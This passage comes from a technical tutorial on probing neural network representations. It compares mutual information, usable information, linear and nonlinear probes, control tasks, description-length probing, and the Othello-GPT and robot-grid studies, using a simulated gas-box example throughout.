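The simulation's designer knows H(T) exactly, so a successful probe proves that the information is there. A probe may fail, however, even when the information is there. For example, BERT's representation of a word in context has, in theory, at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the word alone does. But Pimentel and colleagues' estimate was higher for BERT than for the word alone in only five of the eleven languages they tested.

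Mutual information is relatively easy to estimate when the macrovariable is a single number such as temperature. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that estimators based on neural networks can be reliable when only a few underlying quantities link the two sets of variables, and it supplies consistency checks and confidence intervals. An experimenter can also add a scrambled copy of T to the representation and check that the estimate rises to 3 bits. If it does not, a low estimate for the original representation is little evidence that the representation lacks information about T.

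Requiring compression as well rules out some trivial successes. The *information bottleneck* method looks for a representation that minimises

−I(T;R) + β I(X;R),

where β sets the penalty for each bit about the input. COPY pays for every detail of the microstate, while CUBE and MIX pay for only 6 bits, 3 for temperature and 3 for volume. But both terms ignore invertible maps, so CUBE and MIX still tie with each other and with any arbitrary renumbering of the 64 combinations of T and V. The second term also brings back all the problems of estimating I(X;R).

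### Usable information

Xu and colleagues keep the idea of reduced uncertainty but limit who is doing the guessing. They fix a family F of predictors, each of which takes a representation and returns a probability distribution for T. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_F(T|R) = min over f in F of the average of [−log f[R](T)].

H_F(T|∅) is the same minimum when the predictor receives no representation, and the *usable information* is the difference:

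I_F(R→T) = H_F(T|∅) − H_F(T|R).

Usable information is also commonly called V-information, because Xu and colleagues call the family of predictors V rather than F. They require that predictors always have the option of ignoring the representation, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If F contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

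Restricting F to simple linear predictions gives a familiar quantity. Let each predictor return a normal distribution with variance ½, centred on a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. In nats, the loss −log f is then the squared error plus a fixed number. The fixed number cancels in the subtraction, leaving the variance of T minus the mean squared error, which is R² times the variance of T. A perfect linear representation of T would score 5.25 nats, more than T's whole entropy of 2.08 nats, because the fixed width makes the guess without a representation worse than it needs to be. It is easier to compare the learners if we divide by the variance and use R²:

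| Representation | Mutual information with T | R² from weighted sums | R² from weighted sums that may include squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 3 bits | 0 | 0.999 |
| CUBE | 3 bits | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| MIX | 3 bits | 1 | 1 |
| UNREAD | 3 bits | 1 | 1 |

The four-way tie is gone, but the ranking depends on which family of probes is allowed. COPY is last when probes may only add, but it overtakes CUBE when they may also square, because combining T³ and its square only roughly approximates a cube root. Choosing a family means deciding how powerful a probe may be, and that decision has to come from outside the theory.

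Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. The proof of the data processing inequality assumed that someone who knows X can compute R and use it. A linear predictor given the raw velocities cannot square them, so a learner that computes their average square raises R² from 0 to 0.999. Similarly, decrypting a message makes it useful to a reader without the key. We can therefore credit a learner for its processing by comparing the usable information in its representation with that in its input. By this comparison, CUBE gains 0.87 with linear probes, but if the probes can square their inputs, it does slightly worse than the raw velocities.

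A representation can score lower than the input and still add something to it. To measure what it adds, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give one probe both the baseline and the representation, give another only the baseline, and subtract the second score from the first. They applied this to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The baseline was the model's representation of each word before it had processed any context. A plain comparison of scores had suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. The conditional version showed that only the information already available in the baseline faded, while the information that depended on context persisted.

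Usable information is also easier to estimate, because it only takes training a probe from the family and measuring its loss. Xu and colleagues proved that, for typical families and bounded losses, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, and is larger for more complex families. So the guarantee is strongest for simple probes, which are also the most likely to miss a variable.

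The same idea can repair the information bottleneck. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) replaces both of its terms with versions that count only usable information. The new penalty divides inputs with the same label into arbitrary groups and measures how well a predictor in the family can tell the groups apart. If no predictor can tell them apart, however the inputs are grouped, the representation has kept nothing usable beyond the label. For example, among boxes with T = 2, a linear probe on COPY can pick out those whose first particle is moving right, so COPY is penalised. CUBE and MIX are also penalised if the label is T alone, because they reveal the volume, but they are not penalised if the label is the pair (T, V). Across 562 trained networks, Dubois and colleagues found that those whose hidden layers kept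 less of this extra information tended to do better on new data.

UNREAD gets the maximum score under both families in the table, although none of its later layers reads the coordinate that holds T. "Usable" means usable by predictors in the chosen family, which need not resemble anything in the rest of the network. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems that have the same one bit of usable information about a label, even though one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

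## Linear probes and the structure they do not test

Researchers most often use *linear probes*, the simplest useful family of predictors, which take a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* how researchers used these probes between 2016 and 2019 to compile a long catalogue of what network activations contain. They add that it takes care to work out what such findings imply.

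### Fitting the probe

The experimenter picks a layer, runs the frozen learner on many simulated boxes and records the activations r for each one. They then use least squares on part of the data to find the weights w and constant c that bring w·r + c closest to T, and compute R² on the rest.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear probes at different depths in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured how often each probe named the wrong object. The error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output. No layer can add information about the image, so the layers must have made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

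One argument for requiring a weighted sum is that the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums, so it can read a linearly encoded T in one step. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) develops this argument for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The parts of a transformer exchange information largely through fixed linear maps. A feature that such a map reads has to lie along the same directions of the representation whatever else is in the input.

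Their own experiment shows how much the argument depends on the linear map. They trained a transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The network was using information that no weighted sum of the activations could recover. In some runs, training happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

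The other argument for a linear probe is that it can do little computation of its own. It cannot square a velocity, so it cannot compute a temperature from raw velocities and lead the experimenter to credit the learner with the result. The fit also has a single best value, so the experimenter need not wonder whether a bad score came from a badly trained probe.

This strictness lowers the scores of two of the four learners. MIX and UNREAD score 1, but CUBE scores 0.87 and COPY scores 0. The best straight-line fit for CUBE is T ≈ 2.49 + 0.0124 T³, which predicts 2.5 for a box at T = 1 and 8.8 for a box at T = 8. A learner that stored T with a random error of variance 0.8 would score the same as CUBE, although it would have lost information that CUBE keeps. The score does not distinguish these two cases, but a plot of predictions against true temperatures does, because CUBE's points form a curve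 and the noisy learner's points form a cloud.

### The triangle in Mess3

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success of linear probing on a designed variable. Its simulation, Mess3, is a *hidden Markov model*, a system that moves at random among unseen states and prints a letter at each step. Mess3 has three states. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the new state's letter (A, B or C) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

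Nobody can be sure of the hidden state from the letters. The designed variable is therefore the *belief state*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would give the three states after seeing the letters so far. If b is the current belief, written as a row of three probabilities, the belief after the next letter is

b′ = bM / (sum of the entries of bM),

where the entry of M in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and printing that letter. An observer who starts with one third on each state and sees an A ends up at 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the belief moves to about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

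Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Every letter shrinks the triangle into a distorted copy, shifted towards that letter's corner. The next letter does the same to the copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The fractal triangle appeared in a flat two-dimensional slice of the activations, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fit held when they used 20% of the input sequences to find the map and the other 80% to test it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. This control rules out a map flexible enough to produce the triangle from any activations, but an untrained network would also pass it, because its activations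 depend on the letters too. The triangle sharpened gradually during training, which is better evidence that training mattered.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of Mess3 as a testbed in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. With the numbers above, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659 b₁, where b₁ is the belief in the first state, and the same holds for the other letters. The belief and the next-letter probabilities are therefore affine functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot show whether the network represents the hidden state or only the probabilities that its training directly rewards.

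Shai and colleagues also studied a second process without this problem. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next bit, so a network that tracked only those odds would merge them. The trained network represented them differently. Distances between the beliefs in its activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. But the beliefs were linearly readable only from the activations of all the layers joined together, so probing the layers one at a time would have missed them. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

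Balcells and colleagues ran the test on six language models that other groups had trained on ordinary text. They fed each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models and probed for the belief state. The best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so the activations encoded more than those probabilities.

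Some of that score did not depend on the hidden process, however. Balcells and colleagues also fed the models letters drawn independently, with no hidden state behind them, and probed for the beliefs an observer would have formed from the last few letters. In three of the four families, the R² was still surprisingly high, though usually lower than with the real sequences. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a similar result for eight hidden states that steer the wording of a text. A control network had seen all eight states just as often but had not learned the rules for which state follows which, and its R² was only about 0.08 lower.

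### Where a probe puts its weight

A good fit also leaves open which part of the representation supplied it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) went back to the Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues to find out. They describe the activations by their *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For a component v, the probe's weight is

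w = cov(v, target) / (variance of v + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. *Ridge regression* uses a positive λ.

If a learner stored T/1000 in one coordinate, ordinary least squares would multiply it by 1,000 and achieve an R² of 1. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weight would be only about 0.5, and the R² would drop to 0.001. The choice of penalty therefore affects how little a direction can vary and still count as encoding T.

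On the Mess3 network, the ordinary probe's mean squared error was about 40 times lower than that of a ridge probe with λ = 0.1. But 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, and using the probe to change the activations hardly affected the network's output. Testing on held-out sequences did not reveal the problem, since the ordinary probe's error was still about ten times lower.

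### Why random features suffice

Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers can help a linear probe. When they passed images of handwritten digits through such layers, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a language example, in which a probe on a randomly initialised BERT judged the sentiment of film reviews more accurately than a probe on an untrained model should.

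Kutluozen and colleagues give a proof that explains such results. Let ψ(x; ω) be a feature of the input x with random settings ω, such as one unit of an untrained network. Many smooth variables z can be written as an average over all possible settings, each with its own weight β(ω):

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x; ω).

An untrained layer with d units contains a random sample of d settings. A weighted sum of the units can therefore estimate z in the way a poll estimates the opinion of a country:

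ẑ(x) = (1/d) × [β(ω₁) ψ(x; ω₁) + … + β(ω_d) ψ(x; ω_d)].

The expected squared error is at most K²B²/d, where K is the largest size a feature can take, B² is the average of β², and d is the number of units, so ten times as many units make the bound ten times smaller. A jagged variable needs larger weights, and therefore more units to reach the same bound. The experimenter does not need to know β, because fitting the probe to labelled data finds weights that do at least as well on that data.

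A linear probe for temperature T scores 0 on COPY's velocities. Suppose the velocities then pass through one untrained layer of 1,000 rectified units, each of which takes a random weighted sum of them and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Hotter boxes give larger positive and negative sums. Because the negative ones become zero, the average output is proportional to √T. A linear fit from that average to T has an R² of about 0.95, even though neither COPY nor the layer has learned anything about temperature.

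### Predicting the representation from the variable

Reversing the regression distinguishes cases that an ordinary probe treats as the same. Muzellec and Kar (2025) introduced this test in *Reverse Predictivity* to compare image networks with monkey brains. Neuroscientists had praised some networks as brain-like because their activations predicted neural activity, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units poorly. They report that predictions from one monkey to another work about equally well in both directions, so the mismatch is not just a feature of the method.

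Kutluozen and colleagues put the designed variables in the place of the neurons. Their *reverse R²* is the share of the representation's total variance that a linear function of the variables accounts for:

reverse R² = 1 − (mean of ‖r − Wz − m‖²) / (mean of ‖r − average r‖²),

with the matrix W and the constants m chosen to fit best. If forward and reverse R² are both 1, the representation is an affine copy of the variables with nothing left over.

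A few variables cannot fill a representation that varies in many directions, so the score has a *ceiling*. For k variables, none of them redundant, the ceiling is the share of variance in the k largest principal components. For T alone, the four learners come out as follows:

| Learner | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| CUBE | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.9998 |
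| MIX | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| UNREAD | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Half of MIX's variance comes from volume, so the temperature T can account for at most 0.5 of it. UNREAD falls far short of its ceiling because its nuisance coordinate has nine times the variance of T, not because no later layer reads T. If the nuisance coordinate had a ninth of T's variance instead, UNREAD would score 0.9, and its later layers would still not read T.

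*Spectral concentration* measures whether the variables occupy the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have. The experimenter takes the k largest principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each component's variance that is linear in the variables. For T alone, CUBE scores 0.87 and UNREAD scores 0, because UNREAD's leading direction is the nuisance coordinate. MIX has no leading direction because its two coordinates vary equally, but it scores 1 for the pair (T, V).

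Kutluozen and colleagues tried these measures on the scrambled-cosine simulation, in which untrained networks had matched trained ones. At a width of 1,024 units, two networks trained to report the hidden variables both had a forward R² of 1.000. The network trained with *weight decay*, which pushes weights towards smaller values, had a reverse R² of 0.99, while the one trained without it had a reverse R² of 0.78. A random network of the same width had a reverse R² of about 0.2. The trained networks probably differ because reading a variable from a direction that varies little takes large output weights. Weight decay discourages large weights, so it would push the variables into the directions that vary most.

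Spectral concentration did less well here. The random network's score rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, so at large widths the measure only partly separated trained networks from random ones.

### Pictures drawn from known variables

To test a real network, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a program that draws scenes of four people and two animals from a list of numbers. It can draw each list in an underwater or Western style. The network was DINOv3, which Meta trained on unlabelled images, and the variables were the twelve coordinates that place the figures in the scene.

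Linear probes on the 768 numbers with which DINOv3 summarises an image recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was 0.18, about a third of what the ceiling allowed, against 0.02 for the same network with random weights. The positions therefore account for more of DINOv3's representation than they would by chance, but most of the variation in it comes from something else. In bigger versions of the network, probes recovered the positions more accurately, but the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Part of the advantage over random weights remained when a probe fitted in one style was applied to the other.

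The forward comparison with random weights depended on the ridge penalty. The random network scored 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one tuned by cross-validation. Its activations have much less variance than the trained network's, so the same penalty constrains its probe more.

Raw pixels are a harder baseline to beat. Images shrunk to 32 by 32 gave a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, which is 0.42 of their ceiling. DINOv3's summary did no better than its input by these measures, though averaging DINOv3's activations over the image patches instead gave a higher reverse R², 0.28. The tenfold gap between trained and random weights shows that training changed the representation a great deal, but not that it made the positions more prominent than they already were in the picture.

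On simple images, a random network can have a higher reverse R² than a trained one. On dSprites, which shows plain shapes on a plain background, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09 and its random counterpart 0.61, although the trained network was better at forward decoding. Position and size account for much of the variation in these images, so a random network whose features stay close to the input scores well. The result can also depend on how the experimenter encodes the variables. On another set of simple scenes, the trained network scored 0.56 lower than the random one when cyclic variables were encoded as points on a circle, but 0.08 higher when they were encoded as plain numbers.

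Kutluozen and colleagues therefore claim only that a low score rules out a representation whose main directions of variance are linear in the chosen variables. A variable scores low if it is stored faithfully but along a curve, in a low-variance direction, or in a direction that is active for only a few inputs. For example, CUBE stores the volume V exactly, in its own coordinate, but T³ varies more than 5,000 times as much, so the reverse R² for V is below 0.0002.

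## How powerful a probe may be

A weak probe can miss a variable the learner has encoded, as a linear probe partly does with CUBE, while a strong probe can compute the variable itself. For example, a quadratic probe, which can square its inputs, predicts T from COPY's raw velocities with an R² of 0.999.

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers who study language models argued over how to resolve this dilemma, mostly while asking whether networks had learned grammar. Later work still uses their proposals. A designed variable makes each proposal's weaknesses easier to see.

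### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do on its own. Their *control task* keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For parts of speech, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can only memorise such tags. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as

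selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task may reflect its capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

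This control catches probes that memorise, but it misses the quadratic probe on COPY, which computes T instead. Suppose the control task scrambles the eight temperature levels, so that every box with T = 1 gets the label 5, for example. The quadratic probe on COPY can estimate T, but it can only fit the scrambled labels with a straight line in T, which gives an average R² of 0.14 over all possible scrambles. COPY's selectivity is therefore about 0.86. On MIX or UNREAD, the same kind of probe can use both T and its square, which raises its average score on scrambled labels to 0.29 and lowers its selectivity to 0.71. COPY therefore scores higher than either, even though it did nothing.

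A high score on random labels may also depend on the representation. A representation that keeps words clearly distinct makes any list of word labels easier to learn, so the same probe may score lower with a different one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper gave the opposite result.

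Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard check in their 2026 survey. Newer studies tailor the random labels to a particular shortcut the probe might use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses networks that track a hidden state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes were right about 50% of the time, and the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time.

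*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it. An experimenter whose simulated boxes heat up over time could shuffle temperatures among snapshots taken at the same moment in different runs.

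### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the premise of control tasks in their 2020 paper on information-theoretic probing. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between representation and label, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, no matter how complex it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a "false dichotomy" because the two are equivalent in terms of information. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is a large part of knowing a language.

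They replaced the random labels with a *control function* c, which removes part of the representation R, and measured the gain

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)).

In their experiments, T was a grammatical label, and c kept a word's identity but discarded its context. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity, both in theory and in experiments.

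The argument for the strongest probe is right if the question is whether the information is present, but COPY passes that test without learning anything. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence and wrote that a perfect probe gives insight into the language but not the representation. They urged researchers to define how *easy* information is to extract. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of ease, because a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it has enough units.

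### Paying for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered such a definition. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps Bob predict the labels, but he must also learn the probe. The *description length* is the total number of bits he needs to learn the probe and recover the labels.

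In their *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and Bob train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. A probe that needs few examples gives a short code. Their alternative, the *variational code*, sends the probe's weights explicitly, and uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision.

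Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the temperatures of 1,000 boxes, one at a time, and each temperature is one of eight levels. If Bob has no information about the temperatures, she needs 3 bits for each, or 3,000 in all. If he already has T in unknown units, he needs only two points to draw the line that converts his numbers into temperatures. The first point takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the second, which must have one of the seven other levels, takes log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits. He can then work out every other temperature himself. If his numbers list the levels in scrambled order, Alice has to tell him each level the first time it appears, which takes log₂ 8 + log₂ 7 + … + log₂ 1 = 15.3 bits.

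| What Bob's representation holds | What he has to learn | Bits for 1,000 temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| T in unknown units | A line through two points | 5.8 |
| The eight levels in scrambled order | A table with 8 entries | 15.3 |
| The 64 combinations of T and V, renumbered at random | A table with 64 entries | 174 |
| Raw velocities, with linear probes only | Nothing useful | 3,000 |

The representations in the top three rows all have 3 bits of mutual information with T, and a flexible probe with enough data would read T perfectly from each, so only the description length distinguishes them.

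Description length also separated real labels from random ones on ELMo. With a large probe on the first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags, but the online code took 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. On the layer below, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was still longer, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. Voita and Titov found that description lengths remained stable across ten probe designs, while accuracy did not.

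The length of a probe's code depends on what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) objected in *Pareto Probing* that an experimenter can always choose this agreement to favour certain probes. If Alice and Bob have agreed to average the squared velocities, COPY's code drops from 3,000 bits to almost none, because the agreement already specifies the calculation and isn't counted in the code's length.

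### Curves and ladders

*Pareto Probing* recommends plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity instead of choosing one probe. Complexity might be the size of the probe's weights, the rank of its weight matrix, or its ability to memorise shuffled labels. Pimentel and colleagues showed that considering only the simplest probes leads to absurd results. With very simple probes, the best representation for predicting parts of speech was a list with a 1 for the current word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. It beat BERT because the word's identity is nearly all that such a probe can use.

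The curves for two representations may cross, as those for COPY and CUBE do between linear and quadratic probes. Comparing the areas under the curves would give a single winner, but the result depends on how one measures complexity and the maximum complexity one allows. It also depends on the task. BERT showed little advantage over vectors that ignore context on simple labelling tasks, and a wide gap appeared only when the probe had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of whole sentences.

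Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well increasingly powerful decoders could reconstruct small patches of an image layer's input from the layer's output. They began with the best linear decoder, then added a hidden layer with 1, 4 or 16 times as many units as the image layer has output channels. Each larger decoder started from the linear solution. They also fitted the decoders to shuffled targets to see how much the decoders could fit without any real structure.

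This check had two criteria, set in advance. Going from 4 to 16 times the width had to change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, and R² on shuffled targets had to stay below 0.1 in at least 90%. Only 63% of the 60 cases met the first limit and 58% met the second, so many of the scores were still rising and some of the fit needed no real structure. The difference between trained and random networks was much more stable, keeping its sign in 18 of 20 comparisons between the linear and the widest decoder, with a median change of 0.01.

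### Letting the learner set the limit

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed giving the probe the same architecture as the part of the network that reads the representation next. In terms of usable information, the family F then contains every function that this part could compute with some setting of its weights, so the experimenter no longer has to decide how much power is reasonable.

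They tried this on *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that let one word's representation draw on another's. They built a probe designed like an attention head, gave it new weights and trained it to reconstruct each sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that an English sentence has on average 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and that the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT. A more restricted probe like those in earlier studies extracted only 23 bits. The attention-head probe did much worse on an untrained network.

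The 90% is what BERT's attention heads *could* extract. When Pimentel and colleagues looked at the heads with their original weights, none produced anything that closely resembled the trees. UNREAD would also pass this test, because a retrained copy of its next layer could read the coordinate that the real layer ignores. COPY might pass too, because a next component with a layer of rectified units followed by a weighted sum could compute T from the raw velocities.

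Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing scores only what a representation adds to a baseline. If the baseline is the raw input, COPY adds nothing, whether the probe is linear or quadratic. The method also narrowed the gap between ELMo's two layers. Subtracting the input layer's score from theirs gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of added information about parts of speech, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20.

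The power of the probe still matters. If a probe can square the velocities, the baseline alone scores 0.999, so a learner that computed T itself can earn almost no credit on the test.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known test of these ideas used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played and had to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

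The designed variable was whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but at least 25% on the random one, so the extra power made a large difference only on the trained network.

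Li and colleagues then used the probe to edit the board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit at each subsequent layer because later layers also draw on earlier, unedited activations. If the network used this representation, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. Without an edit, its predictions had an average of 2.68 errors against those moves, counting both missing and illegal moves. Editing cut this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

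These edits are stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. If the probe were computing the board itself, edits based on it would be unlikely to make the network play correctly on an impossible board. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board and that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

### The same board in other words

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the second conclusion by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with the old labels.

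Linear probes failed on the old labels because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This is the same exclusive-or that kept a linear probe from finding the hot boxes earlier. The hidden layer in Li and colleagues' probe had to convert one set of labels into the other. The new labels also made editing simple. To change a disc's colour, Nanda and colleagues added one direction, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, slightly fewer than the nonlinear method. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per board.

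Late in the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read every square correctly, so it did not depend on the full board alone. Edits still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in that part of the game. The network may therefore combine the board with some shortcut.

Nanda and colleagues warned of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagined a model of physics with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravity uses the square, so the square may be the more natural variable, even though the neuron looks like a nonlinear representation of distance. Similarly, if the designer had written the variable as T³, CUBE would score 1 with a linear probe, and a learner that stored T would score 0.87. The natural form also varies within physics: the pressure of an ideal gas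 at fixed volume is proportional to T, while the heat that a black surface radiates is proportional to T⁴.

Whether a linear probe fails therefore depends on both the representation and how the designer wrote the variable down. The remedy is to try other ways of writing it, but this makes the probe more powerful, because a relabelling followed by a linear probe amounts to a nonlinear probe. Someone who tried enough relabellings would eventually find one that worked by chance. The Othello relabelling is convincing because it uses only one extra fact, whose turn it is, and applies the same rule to all 64 squares. It also led to a much simpler method of editing the board, which worked.

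### Changing the rules of the world

A simulation's designer can also change the rules that produced the data, which allows a test with no limit on the probe's power. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, did this with a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. They trained a language model on a million examples. Each example contained a program of six to ten actions, such as "move" and "turn right", and the grid before and after the program ran. The model never saw the grids in between. The probes had to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

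A powerful probe could read the actions from the representation and work out the robot's path itself. To measure how much of the accuracy this explains, Jin and Rinard defined an alternative world in which "turn right", "turn left" and "move" swap meanings. They kept the language model as it was and trained a new probe to predict the robot's states in the alternative world. The probe's job is equally hard in both worlds, because they differ only in which word goes with which action. But the language model has learned the rules of only one. The share of the accuracy that comes from the language model is therefore

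accuracy on the real states − accuracy on the alternative states.

This subtraction needs justification, because the question is what would have happened if the *language model* had learned different rules, and retraining it is expensive. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy when the language model learns in world A and the probe works in world B. Let M be the real world and M′ the alternative. Jin and Rinard require that

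acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

Suppose the experimenter finds that acc(M, M) is greater than acc(M, M′). By the inequality on the right, acc(M, M) must also be greater than acc(M′, M). So training the language model in the real world instead of the alternative makes the real states easier to read. The inequality on the left gives the same result with the two worlds exchanged. Both requirements hold here because the worlds are mirror images.

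Most of the raw accuracy came from the probe, not the language model. Training programs ended after six to ten actions. For states in that range, probes with one and two hidden layers were right about 48% and 51% of the time, but the language model accounted for only about 12 and 15 percentage points of this. For states after fewer or more actions, raw accuracy rose to 52% and 58%, while the language model's share fell to 4 and 7 points. Raw accuracy alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the language model contributed more for this second group of states.

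By the end of training, the difference was positive for every probe and smallest for the linear one. Jin and Rinard therefore see no need to keep probes weak. If a stronger probe is only better at working out the robot's path, it improves equally in both worlds, so the difference between them stays the same.

The method needs an alternative world that produces different data but is just as easy to learn. Such worlds may not exist for natural language, since it is hard to say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The box of particles has no obvious alternative either, but its designer could build one. In one version, T would set the spread of only the odd-numbered particles, while the even-numbered ones kept a fixed spread. The other version would swap the two groups. A quadratic probe on COPY would recover T equally well in both versions, so the difference would be zero. If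 a learner trained on the first version stored the average squared velocity of the odd-numbered particles, the probe would recover T almost perfectly in that version and not at all in the other.

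## Similarity indices: CCA, CKA and representational similarity analysis

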